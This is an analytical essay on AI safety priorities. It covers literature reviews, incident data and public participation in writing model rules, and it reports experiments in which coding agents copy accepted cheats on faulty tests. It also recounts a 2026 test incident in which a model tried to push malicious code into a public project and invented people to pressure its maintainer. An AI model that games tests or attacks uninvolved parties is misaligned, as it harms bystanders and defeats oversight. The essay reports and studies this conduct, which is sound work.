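The academic literature gives a different picture of the field's interests than its tests do. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety is as closely tied to existential risk as people tend to assume. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citation to eleven influential ones. They kept 383 of the nearly 2,800 candidates, read them, and sorted them by the risks each addressed.

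The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The second largest covered lack of monitoring, which includes research on explaining what a model does. The smallest of the eight groups covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward signal, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety and that nobody needs to believe in an existential threat to work on it.

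That is a fair answer to the charge that the field studies only existential risk, but it doesn't answer Lazar and Nelson well, because they criticized a narrow *technical* agenda. The most common type of paper in the review is highly technical: it proposes an algorithm and tests it empirically. The search terms also contributed to the result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics and machine learning, so a search for it will return many papers on noisy data, some by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application. That could rule out a study of how a diagnostic tool fails in a particular hospital, although the systems claim implies that such research is needed.

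Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed much company research, many preprints, and everything on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Those forums are central to the community that Shazeda Ahmed described at Stanford. Ahmed and four colleagues studied its forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Because their work is qualitative, it helps explain how a shared outlook persists, but not how common that outlook is across all safety research. Both accounts can be true, because they describe largely different people. An engineer who makes classifiers robust to noise and a forum member who forecasts the arrival of superintelligence may both say they work on AI safety without ever reading each other's work.

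AI companies have the most money for research and the most capable models. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then sorted these papers into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

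They found that companies' work increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to bias had declined. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes areas of deployment, including medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with any of these.

Strauss and colleagues give two explanations, and limited access to data fits both figures better than commercial incentives do. Companies keep the records of how people use their products, so outside researchers mostly can't study deployment even if they want to. Commercial incentives are a plausible cause, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. But they don't seem to be the main cause, because the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was barely higher at 6%.

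The 4% also covers only what companies publish as research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers report tests of a new model, and could not count unpublished internal work. Anthropic has described some of its monitoring, including Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that Clio covers only users of Anthropic's app and not businesses that build on its models. Companies may therefore know much more about deployment than they publish. That would not ease the concern behind the participation claim, because the people who decide whether a product is safe would also be the only ones with the evidence.

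### Where recorded harms come from

Another way to judge a field's priorities is to compare them with harms that have already happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers all 499 generative AI incidents in two public databases. For each incident, the researchers recorded who suffered, what the harm was, and which technical or human failures most directly contributed to it. Two of them coded the incidents by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. An incident could involve several failures, so the numbers below add up to more than 499.

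| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with how developers collected and used data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

Failures in use played a part in about 60% of the incidents, and malicious use alone played a part in about 40%. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, including fraudsters' imitations of company executives and pornographic images of people made without their knowledge. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of models mainly address harms to users, and that protecting everyone else requires attention to how people use these systems.

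Much of the harm recorded in the data depends on what users do, as the systems claim implies. But, as O'Keefe argued, some remedies still belong in the model. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind pornographic deepfakes, it was built on an openly available image model. The failure counts as malicious use, but the developer might have prevented it by keeping the model from producing such images and making that restriction hard for users to undo. In several of the court cases in the data, a chatbot invented a precedent and a lawyer filed it without checking, and fixing either failure would have prevented the harm.

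The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of harm. Deepfakes of famous people attract news coverage, whereas a company has no reason to announce that its safeguards failed in testing. Both databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a companion chatbot or the loss of artists' livelihoods. There was only one recorded case of addiction and one of job loss. Where a report did not establish that anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed the worst case. Every incident counts equally, whether it is a deepfake advertisement or a death.

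Studies that use different methods can even reach opposite findings. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself. They may be right, but the two teams also used different categories and coders, which could also explain it.

These data settle little for people who worry mainly about catastrophe. A database of past incidents can't contain a disaster that hasn't happened, and a low count is what one would expect for a rare but enormous loss. But the data do undermine the idea that misuse is a distraction from real, present harms, because malicious use is the most common failure in the record. It was also one of the areas for which Rauh and colleagues had found the fewest tests.

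### The safety institutes

In its summary of the three layers, Google DeepMind (2023) called evaluation a shared responsibility and said that developers should release their technology responsibly and governments should uphold public safety. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within weeks. Nelson, as described above, thought the British institute was too narrow from the start, but in May 2024 the British government promised up to £8.5 million in grants for "systemic" AI safety, meaning research on how to protect the society where companies release AI.

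Both governments then changed their institutes' names and priorities. In February 2025 British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

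This is nominally the narrowing that Lazar and Nelson warned about, but politicians did it, and they did not need AI safety researchers to persuade them that bias was unimportant. The interviewee who told Reuel and colleagues about downplaying bias was responding to the same political climate. Critics who blame the narrow agenda on the culture of AI safety should probably give more weight to the effect of elections.

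The UK AI Security Institute's work has also stayed broader than its new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, but also effects on society. The institute found that more than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also reports that models are getting more persuasive, that more people are using them to research political issues, and that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. These findings mostly measure use and ability, so they show where harm might occur but not how much of it there is.

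Public bodies other than safety institutes also matter, and judging a government's priorities by its safety institute alone would miss their work. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that by 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate committee had held a hearing on them.

AI still lacks the routine reporting that other regulated products have. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicine, where regulators collect reports of side effects after a product goes on sale. One such database helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could inflame the heart, and officials responded with a warning and adjusted doses for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Trials before approval are unlikely to catch such an effect. For AI, outsiders rely on voluntary incident databases and whatever companies choose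 to disclose. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have structured access to records of how deployed systems behave, and expect companies to need some legal protection before they agree.

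## Experiments and incidents that test the claims

Few records of deployed AI are public, so much of the best evidence on the systems claim comes from controlled comparisons. Researchers can keep a model the same and change its surroundings, which should change the results a lot if safety is mostly a property of systems. They can also put different models in the same surroundings and measure how much the results differ. Testing the participation claim requires having different people write the rules.

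### The same chatbots with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the surgery's chatbot in a randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

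Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

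| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

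The team read 30 conversations closely and found that participants began 16 of them with an incomplete description, much like the man with chest pain who typed "indigestion". Participants also struggled to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were right, compared with about 39% of those participants wrote down, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random. Part of the final drop, though, occurred because the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed only 1.33, which gave them fewer chances to include a right one.

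Tests without human users did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

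The trial is strong evidence that a capability evaluation can't replace a test with users, but weaker evidence about where to fix the problem. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a developer could train a model to interview its users in the same way. The participants were also paid a small fee to imagine being ill, and the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do any better. The trial has little bearing on the priorities claim, since nobody in this dispute considers bad medical advice an unimportant harm.

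### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents may work mostly among other agents, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when one of them cheats. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments, recording the design and predictions before each one. He tested six commercial models and 20,111 agents, where an agent is one session in which a model submitted work, counted once for each round.

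Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

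Vaid then planted the records himself, which allowed a cleaner comparison. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model he used in most experiments. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted cheat and 86% of the time with it. GPT-5.6 Terra was harder to sway, but its rate still rose from 17% to 58%. Each model's weights and instructions were the same with and without the cheat.

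Small changes in how the team worked also affected how often agents cheated. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, that was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, with no example to copy. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate helped most if it came before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends changing the procedure around the agents so that work is accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

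All these results fit the systems claim very well except those for Claude Opus 5.5. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The surroundings that made most agents cheat had no effect on this model, so the choice of model was itself a powerful safeguard. But Claude models aren't immune in general. Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

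It is also unclear how long the influence lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when those networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

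Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which nobody planted the cheat. One of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a way around the automatic grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead.

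Contagion may be weaker in real incidents than in Vaid's experiments, because agents in real incidents partly choose what they see. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged agents already inclined to cheat more than it led others to start. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because he planted the records and decided which agents saw a cheat.

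### The British test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

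Much of this came from the setup. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the task seemed impossible without going out of bounds. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

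But the setup can't explain the differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI notes that Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

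*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) separated the two influences more carefully, in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

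Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It also gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the invalid reasons the team found supported continuing the attack.

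The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 in 25 runs. Giving the model sixteen relevant facts had not had this effect. This is partly good news for people who design procedures, because AISI had given no such instruction in the original test. Still, nobody should leave an agent connected to the internet if it attacks a bystander in 12% of runs after being told not to.

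The team also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results. GPT-5.5's result is doubtful too, since it usually gave a practical obstacle as its reason for stopping.

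According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on why newer Claude models behaved better. The models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in its successors' reasoning.

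The incident supports both the systems claim and an objection to it. Mythos 5 behaved dangerously across a hundred simulated settings, which supports the objection from misaligned agents that some models carry their hazard from one setting to the next. However, it was trying to complete its assigned task and showed no sign of having its own aims, and a closed network would have made the real attack impossible. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This evidence all comes from hacking tests with safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use.

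The incident also bears on the participation claim. AISI decided how much risk from open internet access was acceptable, and the software maintainer who bore some of that risk had no say.

### Whose interests the objective leaves out

The formal argument for the participation claim is the theorem that Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented at Stanford. He and Simon Zhuang published it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

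Suppose the doctor's surgery divides 100 hours of staff time a week between online bookings and the telephone line. The benefit of each service is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps a little less. The surgery starts with 36 hours on bookings and 64 on the telephone, for a total benefit of 6 + 8 = 14. The manager then asks a program to improve the service but measures only bookings. Moving hours to bookings helps at first, and the total reaches about 14.1 when each service has 50 hours. But the benefit from bookings keeps rising after that, so the program moves every hour to bookings, and the total falls to 10 + 0 = 10. If different patients use the two services, the benefit to those who book online has risen from 6 to 10, while the benefit to those who telephone has fallen from 8 to 0.

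The example assumes that the two services compete for the same limited hours, that the telephone line always has some value, and that the program keeps optimising. If better online booking also shortened the telephone queue, the unmeasured patients might gain as well. The theorem's stronger conclusion, that people can end up arbitrarily badly off, also requires that neglect can do unlimited harm, whereas here the total can't fall below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that outcomes are better if the person can keep revising the objective. In the example, a manager who checked on the telephone patients at 50 hours could have stopped there.

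*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program used in American health care to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

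This case illustrates the theorem only loosely, because cost partly tracks need and nobody was optimising without limit. It fits the systems claim fairly well, since the program was reasonably good at predicting cost and the harm came from how the hospital used the prediction. The evidence for the participation claim is mixed. The designers had overlooked the interests of the people they were supposed to serve, which supports the claim. But outside researchers with access to the data found the problem, and when they worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, the measured bias fell by 84%. This required independent scrutiny, but it did not require giving patients a vote.

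### Asking the public to write the rules

Two experiments tried giving people other than developers some say over how models behave. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with members of US communities that AI developers have seldom consulted. Participants discussed examples of what a language model might write, and the researchers used these discussions to develop a set of rules, which they compared with rules that developers had written. They concluded that deliberation brings out views that people might not express otherwise, along with the context behind them. Focus groups are good at this, but they are too small to show what a whole community thinks. The researchers also didn't train a model on the rules, so the study can't show whether using them would make anyone safer.

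*Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in training a model on principles chosen by the public. Anthropic steers its models with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether it matters who chooses a model's principles.

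The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less bias than the company's model on a test covering nine social categories. It did about as well in language and mathematics, and was rated about as helpful and harmless. But a lower bias score doesn't show that the participants got the model they wanted, and one pair of models isn't enough to show that the public generally writes better rules than a company does.

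The organisers' role also raises doubts about how much authority such a process has. They screened participants for some familiarity with AI, removed some statements, merged others, and decided how much agreement a principle needed. A proposal that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities dropped out because the main groups of voters disagreed about it. If consensus is the test, a minority can take part fully and still lose on the issue that matters most to it. Lazar and Nelson's appeal to human rights offers some protection against that, because a right isn't supposed to depend on winning a vote.

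*Collective alignment* describes a similar exercise that OpenAI ran in 2025. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their preferences with its own written specification. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on and changed some passages. Participants in both companies' exercises had no say in whether to release a model or how to test it, and a decision about testing put the software maintainer at risk in July.
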